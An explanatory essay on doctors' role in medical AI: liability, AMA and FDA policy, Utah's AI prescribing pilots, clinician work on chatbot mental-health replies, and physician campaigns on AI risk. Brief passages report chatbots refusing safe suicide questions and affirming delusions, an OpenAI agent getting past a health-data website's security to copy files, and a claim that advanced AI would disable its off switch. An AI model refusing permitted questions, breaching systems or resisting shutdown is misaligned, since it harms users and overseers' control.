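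Some of the popular examples may not meet that standard. Patients who have taken prednisone for a long time can become dangerously ill if they come off it too fast, so a prednisone calculator can be risky even though its arithmetic looks simple. In an article first published in Forbes, the physician Robert Pearl suggests that doctors could make an app in which patients enter two or three blood pressure readings a day and are reassured if the average stays within the target range. But if a patient's upper figures for three days are mostly around 125 and one is 200, the average may still look acceptable. A doctor looking at the list would see the 200 immediately, but might not think to make the app check for it.

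There is little evidence about what has gone wrong. *Imaging fellow tries vibe coding to solve radiology challenges*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a group that built tools for looking up the safety of contrast agents and for suggesting diagnoses. The group warns that nobody has thoroughly checked these tools for errors and that they belong in research, not diagnosis. *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*, a post by the blogger widal, describes AI-built health software that didn't encrypt stored data, keep one clinic's data apart from another's, or check for consent before recording, because nobody had asked for any of this. One blog post can't show how common such faults are, but they are plausible because the software would appear to work perfectly when a doctor tested it. Small tools that one doctor shares with a few colleagues may also fail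 without anyone outside the department hearing of it.

### Would better AI make the gap irrelevant?

Some people expect AI agents to close the engineering gap by writing, testing and repairing the code, so that a doctor only has to describe the safeguard. Blashki's ten apps suggest that this is already close to true for the coding. Better agents may also fix some of the faults above without being asked, by encrypting patients' data or by asking the doctor what should happen when a single reading is very high.

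Much of the work on the emergency filter was obtaining data rather than writing code. The team needed thousands of real messages, permission to use them, and a link to hospital admissions. A more capable model doesn't supply these, because they belong to institutions that must agree to share them. The leading language models that Basu and colleagues tested could all have written the code for a filter, but none was accurate enough to sort the messages unaided. Newer models may do better, but finding out would take labelled messages and a sound test. A doctor who doesn't know that emergencies are rare in real inboxes could give an excellent agent 41 dramatic cases and trust a misleading result.

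Better AI reduces the need for clinicians as well as programmers. In the LingSante project, models wrote most of the examples and physicians checked a sample. If models come to recognise emergencies more reliably than triage nurses do, teams will need fewer nurses to label messages.

People will still have to decide how many false alarms to accept, even if an agent does the arithmetic. At the lower threshold, the imaginary service catches 15 more emergencies, and someone with authority over the rota has to find about 60 more hours of nursing time to answer the alarms.

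## Who should authorise medical AI, and who should answer for its harm?

Suppose a clinic switches on the emergency filter, and it misses a message from someone having a heart attack. The family might sue the company that sold the filter, the clinic that chose the threshold, or the doctor who read the message on Monday. The doctor probably had the least say in how the filter worked, but in the United States, doctors and hospitals currently carry most of the legal risk when AI contributes to an injury.

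### How liability falls now

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the care fell below what a reasonable doctor would have provided. Claims against manufacturers usually rely on product liability, which covers defective designs and inadequate warnings. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) cites Philips, which recalled millions of breathing machines in 2021 because the foam inside them was breaking down. Doctors had recommended the machines, but Philips was liable because the defect was in its product.

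Responsibility for harm from AI advice is harder to assign, because a doctor usually decides what to do with the advice. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a wrongful death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. The court didn't hold the tool's developer liable, because the developer's licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, but any developer can easily copy the clause. The clause makes doctors responsible for the decision but gives them no new way to check the software.

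In a 2024 article, *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*, Tom Lawton and colleagues argued that clinicians could be blamed for AI recommendations that they don't fully understand and can't control. The clinician does little more than quickly check the AI's answer, but still has the same legal responsibility as before.

Who will be held liable for harm involving medical AI is still mostly a matter of prediction. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics in October 2025 that there had been no documented US malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim, but she thought physicians bore the biggest risk. The law professor Sara Gerke agreed that the burden currently falls on physicians and hospitals. Her team held focus groups with 18 US and EU surgeons, who generally accepted that they were ultimately responsible,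 though some wanted to share responsibility when they had properly followed an AI's instructions.

Contracts can also shift the cost of harm before any case reaches court. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's legal losses, so a hospital that signs one in a vendor's favour could have to pay for the vendor's mistake. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October 2026 liability framework targets such clauses.

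Other countries divide the risk differently. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a doctor sees something suspicious on a scan but withdraws the finding because the AI reports no abnormality, and the patient is harmed. Japan's health ministry treats AI as a tool, so the doctor bears the final responsibility for the diagnosis. Japanese lawyers generally don't count software sold as an online service as a "product", which keeps it outside the country's product liability law. The European Union's updated product liability directive does cover software, and makers can be liable under it without proof of negligence.

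Ueda and colleagues doubt that a vendor in Japan could protect itself just by stating in its terms of use that the physician makes the final judgement. They think vendors probably also have a duty to explain their system's limits and risks, and may have to tell doctors what to do when they disagree with the system. If courts elsewhere take that view, the Alabama clause will offer much less protection.

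Srivastava said that doctors could look negligent for not using AI, or careless for relying on it too heavily. As AI improves, doctors will find it harder to defend overruling it when it was right.

### What doctors, hospitals and manufacturers are asking for

The AMA has responded with two sets of policies. In June 2026, its delegates told it to seek laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI. Henry writes in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that such tools would have to fit into a physician-led team, operate at the treating physician's direction, and come with auditable data on safety and efficacy.

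The June policies are stricter about AI that health insurers use to refuse payment. The AMA opposes letting AI replace physicians in these decisions and wants physicians with appropriate expertise to review them. It wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, sources and version history of the tool behind a refusal. It also calls for audits at least once a year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change materially.

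The delegates "highly recommended" training before doctors use AI to write their notes. One reason to treat insurers more strictly is that they save money when their software refuses care, whereas a doctor gains nothing from a wrong note. But updates can make note-writing AI less safe too, so it also needs re-testing after every material change.

In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires doctors to use a product and its errors cause harm, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible.

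This last demand is the easiest to defend. An employed doctor who must use a triage tool can't avoid its faults by choosing a better one, and the hospital that chose it could have tested it first. Legal and medical experts warned that such a tool might misjudge how serious a case is without the attending doctor knowing, in which case the doctor could hardly overrule it.

In November, the AMA also adopted a policy that only people can hold a physician's licence, which it announced in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. Its delegates had asked it in June to study the licensing of autonomous AI. The policy rules out one form of such licensing, much as some members had urged in the resolution submitted in March.

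Hospitals would rather developers and vendors monitored how AI performs, because many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify from outside. That concern is reasonable, but vendors can't see everything either. Researchers at a hospital discovered the Epic sepsis model's poor performance by comparing its alerts with what had happened to the hospital's own patients. A rule that left monitoring to vendors would work only if hospitals had to share their results with them.

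AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI in medical devices. It also wants the agency to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Few people would want an appointment scheduler to face the same checks as a cancer detector, but companies often learn a product's actual risk by monitoring it. Light monitoring based on expected risk could therefore miss products that turn out to be riskier than expected.

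Each group thus wants somebody else to carry more of the burden. *The medico-legal lens on AI use by Canadian physicians* (2024) proposes a more principled rule, that each party should bear responsibility in proportion to its influence on the risks. Its publisher, the Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), is itself a body that protects doctors. In the emergency filter, the rule would make the vendor answerable for a model that fails on misspelled words, the clinic for setting the threshold too high, and the doctor for reading an alarm and ignoring it.

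### Final authority and a liability shield

The AMA wants the treating physician to direct the AI, and it also wants the law to protect that physician when the AI causes harm. Someone who insists on making the final decision should normally accept the blame when it is wrong. If doctors could approve an AI's advice without being liable for following it, patients would have good reason to question the purpose of that approval.

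A person can make the final decision without controlling everything that goes into it. A surgeon decides whether a patient should have a pacemaker, but we don't expect the surgeon to pay if the battery has a hidden fault. In a similar example from the AMA, an AI system bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician can't verify what it used. The system's developer could fix that fault for every patient at once, while each doctor could at best catch it in a single patient.

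This reply justifies protecting doctors from liability for errors that a careful doctor couldn't have detected, but not for approving penicillin when the patient's allergy is on the screen. It also weakens the AMA's case for keeping doctors in charge, because their approval doesn't prevent errors they can't detect. The AMA can consistently say that doctors catch some errors and should answer for missing those, while companies answer for the rest. But then it has to accept that physician approval is only a partial safeguard, as the trials with planted errors also suggest.

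The words "as intended" may cause more trouble than the principle. Manufacturers normally write the instructions for their products, and if those instructions tell doctors to verify every output independently, a doctor who misses an error hasn't used the product as intended and loses the protection. The instructions would then have the same effect as the Alabama clause. Legislators could prevent this by judging doctors on what a reasonable doctor could have checked in the time available.

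A badly written liability shield could also make doctors worse at checking the AI's output. If the law protects a doctor who follows the AI but not one who overrules it, a doctor with doubts is safer agreeing. The doctor in Ueda and colleagues' example would have even more reason to withdraw a correct finding. Protection would have to cover reasonable decisions both to follow the AI and to overrule it.

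Patients worry instead that they could win in court and receive nothing, if the doctor is shielded from liability and the AI company has no money. Compulsory insurance would fill much of that gap. It might also make products safer, since an insurer has to estimate how often a product fails before setting a price.

Ueda and colleagues go further and suggest borrowing an idea from the debate on self-driving cars. A fund or compulsory insurance scheme would pay injured patients quickly, without making them prove negligence, and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. This suits AI well, because a patient would struggle to prove whether the fault lay in the software, the hospital's settings or the doctor's reading. Recovering the money matters for safety, because a company that caused harm would have less reason to fix the problem if it never had to repay the fund.

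### Judging AI as a device or as a doctor

In the United States, medical AI is authorised mainly through device regulation. A manufacturer states what its product is for, such as finding bleeding on brain scans, and shows the FDA how well it does that job. This works well for software with one task, but nobody can test a separate claim for every question people might ask a general-purpose model. Much of the AI in health care also falls outside the FDA's authority.

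Authorisation can also affect who pays for harm. Medical Economics describes a 2024 Louisiana case, *Dickson v. Dexcom*, in which a court considered whether a manufacturer could use one kind of FDA authorisation to block injury claims. The case didn't directly involve AI, but many AI devices reach the market by the same route. If companies can use authorisation as a defence, a weak review would both let a bad product onto the market and make it harder for injured patients to sue.

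In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that raises the possibility of assessing generative AI somewhat as the medical profession assesses physicians. Examiners test trainee doctors on a sample of diseases, senior doctors watch them at work, and everyone then assumes they are also competent in cases nobody tested. The AMA has responded to the FDA's work on generative AI by calling for risk-based oversight.

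An AI's competence at one task may not carry over to others as a doctor's does. Someone who has passed medical exams and completed several years of supervised practice will almost certainly tell a patient with crushing chest pain to get help. A language model can outscore most doctors on an exam and still leave out the one step that matters, as the NOHARM results showed. An assessment modelled on medical training would therefore have to rely much less on exams and much more on supervised work with real patients, including cases that examiners would consider too easy to set for a doctor.

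Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel set out a framework for licensing AI in JAMA in May 2026. (Emanuel also co-wrote the essay predicting that doctors will soon make AI's care worse.) Licensing is attractive because a regulator can limit a licence, extend it as evidence accumulates, and revoke it. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts also want AI that prescribes to meet rigorous standards comparable to those for doctors (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

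A licence for software would differ from a doctor's in at least two ways. The threat of losing a licence influences doctors because their living depends on it, but with software that threat has to fall on the company. Suspension would also be more disruptive. When a board suspends a doctor, one practice has to find a replacement, but suspending an AI that renews prescriptions for a million people could leave all of them short of their medicines in the same week. A regulator might hesitate to do that, and a company that knew this would have less to fear.

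The AMA distinguishes AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine itself, but its position is closer to licensing than that distinction suggests. Its October framework for agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself, holds that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). Authority that grows with evidence is most of what a limited licence would provide. The remaining disagreement is over whether the software can hold that authority itself or a physician must always hold it on the software's behalf, which is the arrangement Utah has chosen.

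### Utah's prescribing pilots

In 2024, Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The head of the agency that regulates the field must approve the waiver. Each waiver agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. The waivers don't affect the FDA's powers.

The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the AI can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. In the first phase, a licensed physician had to approve every renewal.

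On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. They also invited the board to review the data and comment on future proposals.

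The state's argument was sound for the first phase but didn't address the later ones, when the AI would issue renewals before any doctor had looked at them. The board later set up a working group on AI, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists consulting that group as a step in approving any clinical pilot. Companies must revise their proposals in response to the feedback, so doctors on the board can change the terms of a pilot, though they still can't stop one.

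The second kind of pilot lets AI start a treatment. In October 2026, Utah approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The service starts at $4.99 a month. The patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or refer children, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

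ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of review:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient.
- In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
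- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case with a side effect or a referral to a human.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

Every prescription is still issued under the licence of a human physician, whom the state calls the prescriber of record. In the last stage, that physician's name will appear on many prescriptions that no physician has read. This looks like a liability sink, but it also resembles the standing orders under which nurses give vaccines. The doctor answers for the order and for who may follow it, without watching each injection. Whether Nolla's arrangement is fair to its physicians depends on whether they can change the AI's rules or stop it from prescribing when they see a problem.

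Utah also gives the company much more responsibility than the Alabama developer had. Companies in the pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use, and patients keep all their usual rights to sue. Before enrolling anyone, a company must have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, or insure itself. Self-insurance is weaker because a young company can pay claims only while it has money.

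Bressman said that Utah, in its earlier prescription-renewal pilot, had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the state's agreements with AI companies don't license them to practise a regulated profession. The office is legally right, since each agreement covers one product and a few tasks, and the state can end it at any time. But the distinction makes little difference to the patient, because the AI sends the prescription to the pharmacy either way.

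### What 500 reviews can show

Suppose each patient needs one prescribing decision and the acne AI gets one in 1,000 seriously wrong. The chance that 100 reviewed decisions include at least one such error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. For 500 decisions, it is 39%, so the AI would probably get through 500 reviews without making a serious mistake.

The table below gives the same calculation for a worse AI, along with the highest error rate that a perfect record could plausibly hide. ("Plausibly" means that an AI with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing a perfect record.)

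| Decisions reviewed | Chance of at least one error if 1 in 100 is seriously wrong | Chance of at least one error if 1 in 1,000 is seriously wrong | Highest rate a perfect record could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | about 1 in 34 |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | about 1 in 167 |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | about 1 in 1,000 |

The reviews can thus expose an AI that is often dangerous. After 500 reviews without a serious error, the state could be fairly sure that the AI makes such errors in fewer than one case in 100. It would need about 3,000 to be fairly sure that the rate is below one in 1,000. The lower standard may be good enough for acne creams, where a wrong choice usually means irritated skin or a wasted month, but it wouldn't be for heart medicines.

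Continued sampling helps, but it finds rare errors slowly. If Nolla's AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, the 10% sample would add 100 reviews a month. At one serious error per 1,000 prescriptions, the AI would make about 12 in a year. The sample would include about one of them on average, and would have a 30% chance of including none. Physicians would also see the cases in which a patient reported a side effect, which should reveal some of the other errors.

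These figures all assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers missed half of them, the chance of finding at least one error in 500 decisions would fall from 39% to 22%. Using two independent physicians in the first stage should help, but they work from the same questionnaire and photographs as the AI. If a woman doesn't know she is pregnant, or doesn't mention it, the physicians could approve the same unsuitable prescription as the AI, and the state would record the case as agreement.

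The 95% agreement target, which allows five disagreements among the first 100 patients, is less demanding than it sounds. If doctors would give nearly all suitable patients the same cream, a program that always prescribed it could meet the target without assessing anyone. The state also requires that the AI miss none of the automatic exclusions before it advances. This is probably the more useful condition, provided enough such patients turn up, because the AI has to recognise them.

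Errors may also cluster in certain groups of patients. If people with a particular skin tone made up 2% of users, there would be a 13% chance that the first 100 users included none of them. A clinician could ask the company to review extra cases from that group, or cases where the patient only just qualified for treatment. These targeted reviews should find more problems than a random sample of the same size, but the state would still need the random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

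Utah has already corrected one sampling problem in the Doctronic pilot. Under the original agreement, the AI could move to the second phase after 250 total prescriptions. With 192 drugs on the list, that averaged 1.3 prescriptions per drug, so the AI could have advanced by renewing common blood pressure pills many times without ever renewing some riskier drugs. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart rhythm medicine that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

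None of these reviews measures whether patients get better. Acne treatments usually take two or three months to work, but the first stage of Nolla's pilot can end after four weeks. About three months after Doctronic's launch, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. To find out whether the acne AI is as good as a doctor, Utah would need doctors to treat similar patients, and reviewers to judge both sets of results without knowing whether the AI or a doctor had prescribed the treatment.

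## Should doctors have a say over general-purpose AI?

In Utah's acne pilot, a physician is the prescriber of record for everything the AI prescribes. But when someone tells ChatGPT that an aircraft is stealing his thoughts, no doctor is professionally or legally responsible for the reply. Doctors' claim to a say therefore depends on whether their knowledge would make such replies safer. They know a great deal about psychosis and less about biological weapons, and they have no special knowledge of whether people could keep control of an AI much smarter than themselves.

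### What 170 clinicians did for ChatGPT

During 2025, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI with conversations in which a chatbot could badly hurt a vulnerable person. They belonged to the company's physician network, which by then included psychologists. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, or advising on the general approach.

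OpenAI wrote guides that describe worrying conversations and what good and bad replies to them look like. Outside experts reviewed its definitions. The company then used the guides to train and evaluate the model. It also revised its published rules for model behavior to say more explicitly that models should support users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming delusions, and look for indirect signs of suicide risk.

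| Subject | Users affected each week | Fall in bad replies in live use, compared with GPT-5 in August 2025 | Fall in bad replies on hard cases as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Replies passing the automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

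These percentages of users are small, but 0.15% came to about 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI's headline figure was a 65% to 80% fall in replies that broke its own guides in live use. The clinicians, who reviewed about 1,800 replies, saw a smaller improvement. They compared the new model with an older one on harder conversations, so the gap doesn't prove that the company's measure was too generous. But a model trained on a set of guides tends to do well when marked against them, so the clinicians' ratings deserve more weight. A 39% fall still leaves about six bad replies for every ten that GPT-4o gave.

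The clinicians agreed about whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If they had approved of half the replies, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, so this is moderate agreement at best. One of OpenAI's published examples suggests a reason. A frightened user writes that a vessel above his house is stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model tells him that no outside force can do that, leads him through a breathing exercise, and suggests talking to a professional or a friend. Some clinicians would approve of contradicting him so plainly, but others learned not to argue with a delusion because the patient may stop talking to them.

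### What outside tests found

The outside study *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* tested three versions of ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025, shortly before this update. Researchers wrote 79 messages containing psychotic symptoms and 79 ordinary ones, and sent them all to each version. Clinicians rated the replies blind, from completely appropriate to completely inappropriate.

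In the study, published in JAMA Psychiatry in 2026, the odds of a worse rating for ChatGPT's free version were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*. For GPT-5 Auto, a paid version, they were nine times as high. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, gives 26 instead of 43 for the free version. Odds ratios make a difference look larger than it is when bad replies are common. If 10% of ordinary messages and 80% of psychotic ones got a worse rating, bad ratings would be eight times as common, but the odds would be 36 times as high. Even so, the free version gave the worst replies, and its users probably include many people who can't afford a psychiatrist.

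OpenAI released its improved model on 3 October (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025), five weeks after the test, so the study can't show whether the clinicians' work helped. The study also used single messages, while real delusions often develop over many messages.

A later test came closer to real use. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark from the company Mpathic, in which trained psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots. Licensed clinicians wrote the scenarios with both explicit and subtle signs of risk, and the chatbots had trouble with the subtle ones. Suppose a man mentions over an hour that he has given away his guitar, found a new home for his dog and finally feels calm. None of these messages is alarming alone, but together they would worry a psychiatrist. OpenAI has since described further updates meant to help ChatGPT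 notice risk that emerges gradually.

Chatbots from different developers can respond differently to the same questions. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* describes a study that tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions that clinicians had sorted by risk. None of the three directly answered the most dangerous questions. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, such as requests for suicide statistics, but Gemini did so only 25% of the time. The chatbots were less consistent on questions of intermediate risk. Clinical advice is probably most valuable for those, because refusing to answer can also do harm, for example when a mother asks which signs mean that her son is in danger.

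### The AMA's request to Congress

Courts and regulators are also scrutinizing chatbots. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* says that a court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that lawyers plan to file more. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, Character.AI, Snap and xAI how they protect children and teenagers who use their chatbots as companions.

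In April 2026, the AMA wrote to three congressional groups about chatbots that people use for mental health. The safeguards it wants, according to the American Medical Association's *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*, include:

- clear disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, and a ban on posing as a licensed clinician
- no diagnosis or treatment of mental illness without regulatory review
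- systems that detect a risk of self-harm, calm the conversation and refer the person to help immediately
- continued safety monitoring, reports of harmful events, and rigorous standards for tools that children use
- limits on advertising, especially to minors
- limits on what companies collect, keep and share

Clinicians have the most to offer on crisis detection, since they know how people at risk talk and what tends to calm them down. They could also make harm reporting more effective. Doctors are often the first to notice when a drug injures someone, and emergency psychiatrists could similarly ask new patients whether they had been talking to a chatbot. Advertising and data storage aren't medical subjects, so on those the AMA is one of many groups with a reasonable claim to be heard.

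The ban on unreviewed diagnosis is the hardest request to implement, because ordinary device rules often don't cover chatbots. American law defines a medical device largely by what its maker intends it to do. Software sold for detecting strokes is therefore a device, but a program sold for writing emails, fixing code and answering questions generally isn't, even if thousands of people ask it about strokes. The AMA's proposal would focus on the effect instead, requiring FDA review when a chatbot's output works as clinical care rather than general information, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026).

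That is a better test in principle, because what the chatbot tells users affects them, whatever its maker intended. But the same product can pass and fail it in one conversation. "Depression often causes early waking" is information, and "you have depression and should take this drug" is care. "What you describe sounds like depression" could be either. Regulators can't review each sentence, but they could require a developer to show how its model behaves across a large set of test conversations written by clinicians.

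A strict rule could also make chatbots less helpful. In July 2026 a former pastor, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI for the unauthorised practice of medicine. A physician's essay about the case, Doximity's *What Happens When Chatbots Give Medical Advice?*, suggests that AI companies could respond by refusing all health questions, answering only doctors, or attaching a warning to every reply. The essay argues that doctors already know from their electronic records that people click away constant warnings. If a chatbot gives the same warning about an ingrown toenail as about a heart attack, the warning is useless to someone with chest pain.

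The essay also points out that a stroke recognised in time with a chatbot's help never becomes a news story. A system that collected only reports of harm would have the same bias, and regulators who relied on it could ban advice that does more good than harm.

### Helping someone make a biological weapon

A chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon could do far more damage to public health than one that gave bad advice about reflux. *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats*, written from a public health perspective, discusses such misuse alongside the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. Ord's estimate covers every cause, not just AI and biology.

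Doctors know what an attack would look like in patients. In October 2001, an infectious disease doctor in Florida recognised anthrax in a newspaper photo editor, the first of five people to die in that year's attacks. Doctors can also judge which treatments would work and how soon intensive care would run out of beds.

Very few doctors have any of the knowledge needed to judge whether an AI's answer would help someone carry out an attack. Biologists who have grown dangerous microbes know which steps beginners fail at, and can recognise the one sentence in a long answer that would get a beginner past them. Security specialists know who might attempt an attack, how such people disguise their questions, and what they could find without AI.

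A doctor's instincts could even be misleading in tests for weapons misuse. NOHARM, a test that physicians helped to create, penalises omissions, whereas a developer testing for weapons misuse wants the model to leave out the important steps.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether practising clinicians take part in developers' tests for biological misuse. OpenAI's descriptions of its clinicians' work cover health and emotional distress but don't mention weapons. Some of the biologists who run these tests may also have medical degrees, but a medical degree isn't the most important qualification for the work.

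Clinicians could do a lot to keep these safeguards from blocking ordinary medicine. Botulinum toxin is a deadly poison, but doctors also inject it to treat muscle spasms. An emergency doctor might need to know how to tell smallpox from chickenpox, or how long antibiotics still help after exposure to anthrax. Infectious disease doctors could write several hundred such questions, and developers could check that each new filter allows them. Biologists would have to decide where a question about treating a disease becomes one about producing the microbe. If the two groups disagreed, developers should usually side with the biologists, because nobody can take back a dangerous method once it is out, while a doctor whose question is refused can open a textbook or phone a colleague.

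### Doctors who warn about AI itself

Some doctors want their profession to warn the public about advanced AI as a whole. In May 2023, Federspiel and co-authors did so in *BMJ Global Health*. BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D* summarises the three threats they described. Governments and other powerful groups could use AI to watch and manipulate people, and at least 75 countries besides China were expanding AI surveillance. Armies could mass-produce weapons that choose and kill people without human supervision. Automation could eliminate tens or hundreds of millions of jobs within a decade.

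They saw a broader danger in self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could learn the full range of human tasks. They called for a moratorium on developing it until governments regulate it properly.

Medical knowledge supports only part of this argument. Public health researchers have good evidence that unemployment is associated with worse health, for example, but no comparable evidence about AGI. On AGI, Federspiel and co-authors appealed to the precedent of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). They wrote that IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize because it assembled "principled, authoritative and evidence-based arguments" about nuclear war, and that doctors "must do the same with AI". Becker's Hospital Review quotes the passage in *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ* and notes that members of IPPNW were among the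 authors.

*Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?* (Lee, Kellis and colleagues, 2025) recounts how doctors campaigned against nuclear weapons well before IPPNW. The physician Albert Schweitzer published a warning about nuclear tests in 1957, and President Eisenhower suspended American testing the following year. Researchers in St Louis then found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Their results, along with lobbying by Physicians for Social Responsibility, contributed to President Kennedy's decision to sign the 1963 treaty banning above-ground tests.

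The American doctor Bernard Lown, the Soviet doctor Yevgeniy Chazov and several others founded IPPNW in 1980. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 and had some part in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In 2006, it started a campaign for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for that treaty, but no country with nuclear weapons supports it. Lee and colleagues want more doctors to join such campaigns, so they may overstate doctors' influence. The American and Soviet governments had plenty of other reasons to sign the 1987 treaty.

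Doctors have continued to campaign against nuclear war. *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* (Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, 2023), a joint editorial by medical journal editors, called on health professionals to alert the public and political leaders to the danger. Ira Helfand, who co-wrote it, has since signed a similar appeal about AI.

That appeal comes from Physicians for AI Safety, which three doctors launched in September 2026. One of them, the British GP Richard Armitage, had already argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) that AGI could harm public health through deliberate misuse or loss of control. The group's one-sentence statement calls for making the prevention of "severe harm from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Physicians For AI Safety* (Deaton, 2026) reproduces a letter in which Armitage explains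 that the statement is short so that people can sign it without endorsing any forecast or policy.

Its wording closely follows the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, but replaces "extinction" with "severe harm". This makes it easier to sign but less informative about what the signers are worried about. One doctor might sign because she fears human extinction, and another because a chatbot encouraged one of his patients to stop taking lithium.

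Australia's prime minister also revealed in late September, according to Armitage's letter, that one of OpenAI's agents had got past the security of a government health data website and copied files that weren't public. OpenAI noticed only weeks afterwards. Doctors have a direct interest in the security of health data, but they would have to rely on security engineers to explain how the agent got in and whether it could happen again.

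Medicine's official bodies have said much less about such risks. The WMA's 2025 statement is about AI in medical care. Deaton links Physicians for AI Safety's sentence with six prominent physician organisations, but the joint statement from those six, which the ACP published, defended doctors' expertise against claims that AI is better informed. The *AMA Journal of Ethics* devoted its August 2025 issue to human extinction and health care, with a note that its articles don't necessarily reflect AMA policy. Physicians for AI Safety therefore speaks for the doctors who sign its statement, not for the whole profession.

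### Experts on casualties

Doctors spoke about nuclear war as experts on casualties. They could describe burns and radiation sickness. About 210,000 people had died in the immediate aftermath of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The doctors' best argument was that no hospital system could cope with the injured after a nuclear war, so the only useful treatment was prevention. Their clinical knowledge made this argument credible, and the argument challenged governments that were planning for survival. Doctors didn't need to understand how warheads worked to make it, because nobody disputed that the weapons would work.

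Most of the disagreement about AI is over whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, by what route and how soon, and doctors know less about these questions than about the effects on health. BJGP Life's *Artificial general intelligence* predicts that a vastly intelligent machine would "almost certainly" disable its own off switch. That may be right, but the claim is about how machines behave, so publication by a journal for GPs doesn't make it more likely to be true.

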